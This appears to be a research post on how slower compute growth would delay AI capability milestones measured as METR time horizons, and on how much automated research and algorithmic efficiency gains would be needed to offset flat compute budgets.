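Nesov had earlier put the cost of compute at roughly $10 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, the 40 gigawatts in these estimates would cost one lab about $400 billion a year, which is five times Anthropic's annualized revenue in October 2026.

### How a slowdown would delay AI capabilities

METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, which is the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long those tasks take humans. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines how slower compute growth would affect time horizons.

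In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. Efficiency improves through experiments, which use compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A<sup>1−β</sup>E<sup>λ</sup>

The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find, and λ how much extra experiment compute helps. If experiment compute grows steadily, efficiency settles at a growth rate λ/β times as fast. When training and experiment compute grow together, this gives

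growth of Y = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth of compute,

where γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1% more training compute. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. With their estimate of 0.454 for γ and a published estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, ten times the compute lengthens the time horizon nearly eightfold, once algorithms have caught up.

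To check whether γ is constant, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A straight line on logarithmic axes, with the same slope for both families, explained about 91% of the variation, or 95% after they corrected for how efficiently each model used its compute. They don't regard two families as decisive evidence, and the gains levelled off slightly among the largest models.

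One forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections from 2025, under which its compute keeps growing at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In this forecast, AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 if compute growth did not slow. AI that completes them 80% of the time is delayed by seven years.

A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones. Suppose the time horizon's doubling time rises from seven months to 14. A milestone three doublings away then arrives 21 months late, and one six doublings away arrives 42 months late. If the gains from compute are levelling off, even the milestone of one-week tasks arrives seven years late instead of two. Including human researchers in the model changes little, because halving compute growth would still slow the time horizon's growth by about 45%.

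*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* is somewhat more optimistic. It projects that AI will complete one-month tasks half the time by 2030–2032, though not yet 80% of the time, before growth slows further. It attributes the later slowdown to cost, since a 5-gigawatt campus would need $140 billion of computing equipment and another $60 billion for buildings, cooling and power.

Becker (2025), in *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity*, also suggested that money could become a tighter limit than power, because even large companies and governments cannot raise spending indefinitely. Epoch AI estimated that capital spending on AI would approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output and 3% of US GDP. Once the leading labs use most of the world's AI chips, this spending would have to more than double each year for their compute to keep growing 4x a year. If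 spending doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would match the size of today's US economy by about 2032 and exceed that of today's world economy by 2034.

Compute would still grow if capital spending stopped rising. Suppose the world has the equivalent of 50 million H100s at the end of 2026, having added 30 million that year. If spending stayed the same and chips delivered 1.49x as much compute per dollar each year, the world would add about 45 million in 2027 and 67 million in 2028. If no chips were retired, the stock would grow 1.9x in the first year and 1.7x in the second, with annual growth gradually slowing toward 1.49x. This is why Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop suddenly.

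The dates in Whitfill and colleagues' forecast are probably too late. The forecast used a seven-month doubling time for time horizons, but METR's January 2026 update showed them growing much faster since 2024, while OpenAI's compute kept growing about 4x a year. Growth in time horizons can evidently speed up without a matching change in compute growth, perhaps because labs began using much more of their compute for reinforcement learning.

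Whitfill and colleagues also assume that compute, not labour, limits algorithmic research. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI research keeps speeding itself up without more hardware. Their forecast of a slowdown therefore assumes that automated researchers won't help much, and can't be used as evidence for that.

### What research automation would have to achieve

The best ECI score has risen 14 points a year, with each 2.7-fold increase in training compute adding 6.5 points. If flat budgets slowed compute growth from 3.55x to 1.4x a year and algorithms kept improving as before, a rough calculation puts the ECI gain at about 8 points a year. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to experiment compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the gain would eventually fall to about 4 points a year.

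Automated research could keep budgets growing if it raised enough revenue. At Nesov's rate of 2.35x a year, OpenAI's compute spending would rise from $50 billion in 2026 to $1.5 trillion in 2030. That would be about 30 times the company's annualized revenue in November 2026 and 8% of current US labour income.

The required growth rate looks more achievable than the final sum. At 14 ECI points a year, each point would have to raise revenue by about 6%. The AI Futures Project's figures work out to about 17% per point, though not all of that was due to better models. Research automation would therefore have to keep progress from slowing, but not speed it up, and produce models that businesses far beyond software would pay for.

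OpenAI doesn't seem to be planning for its spending to keep growing 2.35x a year. It forecasts spending $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, about a quarter of what that trend would cost from 2026 onwards. Starting from $50 billion, the forecast implies growth of roughly 1.5x a year. Actual spending may turn out higher, as it did in 2026, when it tripled.

The other way to avert the slowdown is to make algorithms more efficient. With flat budgets, algorithms would have to improve an extra 2.5x each year to replace the lost compute. How much faster research would have to go depends on how fast algorithms are improving now. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates ranging from 1.5x to 10x a year.

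| Algorithmic progress now, per year | Needed with flat budgets | Required speedup in research |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 3.8x | 3.3 times |
| 2.5x | 6.3x | 2.0 times |
| 3x | 7.6x | 1.8 times |
| 3.5x | 8.9x | 1.7 times |
| 10x | 25x | 1.4 times |

The two lowest figures come from Gundlach and colleagues and cover only pretraining, at small and frontier scale. Whitfill and colleagues' own estimate is 3.5x, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2x to 37x.

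If the current rate is 3x, an improvement that now takes a year would have to arrive in six and a half months. Under the CES formula with r = −0.2, a lab could at first achieve this with about four times its current research labour, which doesn't seem out of reach for automation.

Keeping it up would be much harder. If algorithmic efficiency grows only as fast as research effort, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, research effort would have to grow 7.6x a year while experiment compute grew only 1.4x. If r is 0 and labour and compute matter equally, research labour would have to grow about 41x a year. Better algorithms and chips would let the lab run about 11 times as many AI researchers each year, so each would also have to become almost four times as productive every year. If r is below 0, no amount of labour would be enough in the long run.

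In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), AI that can do more kinds of research task raises the ceiling on what research could achieve, but also spreads the same chips over more tasks. Without gains in efficiency, the number of automated researchers stays fixed and growth cannot keep accelerating. A lab with a flat budget would therefore need its researchers to work on making AI cheaper to run as well as more capable.

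Even modest budget growth makes the task much easier. If spending grew 1.5x a year, as OpenAI's forecast implies, compute would grow about 2.1x a year, and algorithms would have to improve 5x a year instead of 7.6x. With r at 0, research labour would have to grow about 12x a year. The lab could still run 11 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before, so each would need to become only about 15% more productive a year.
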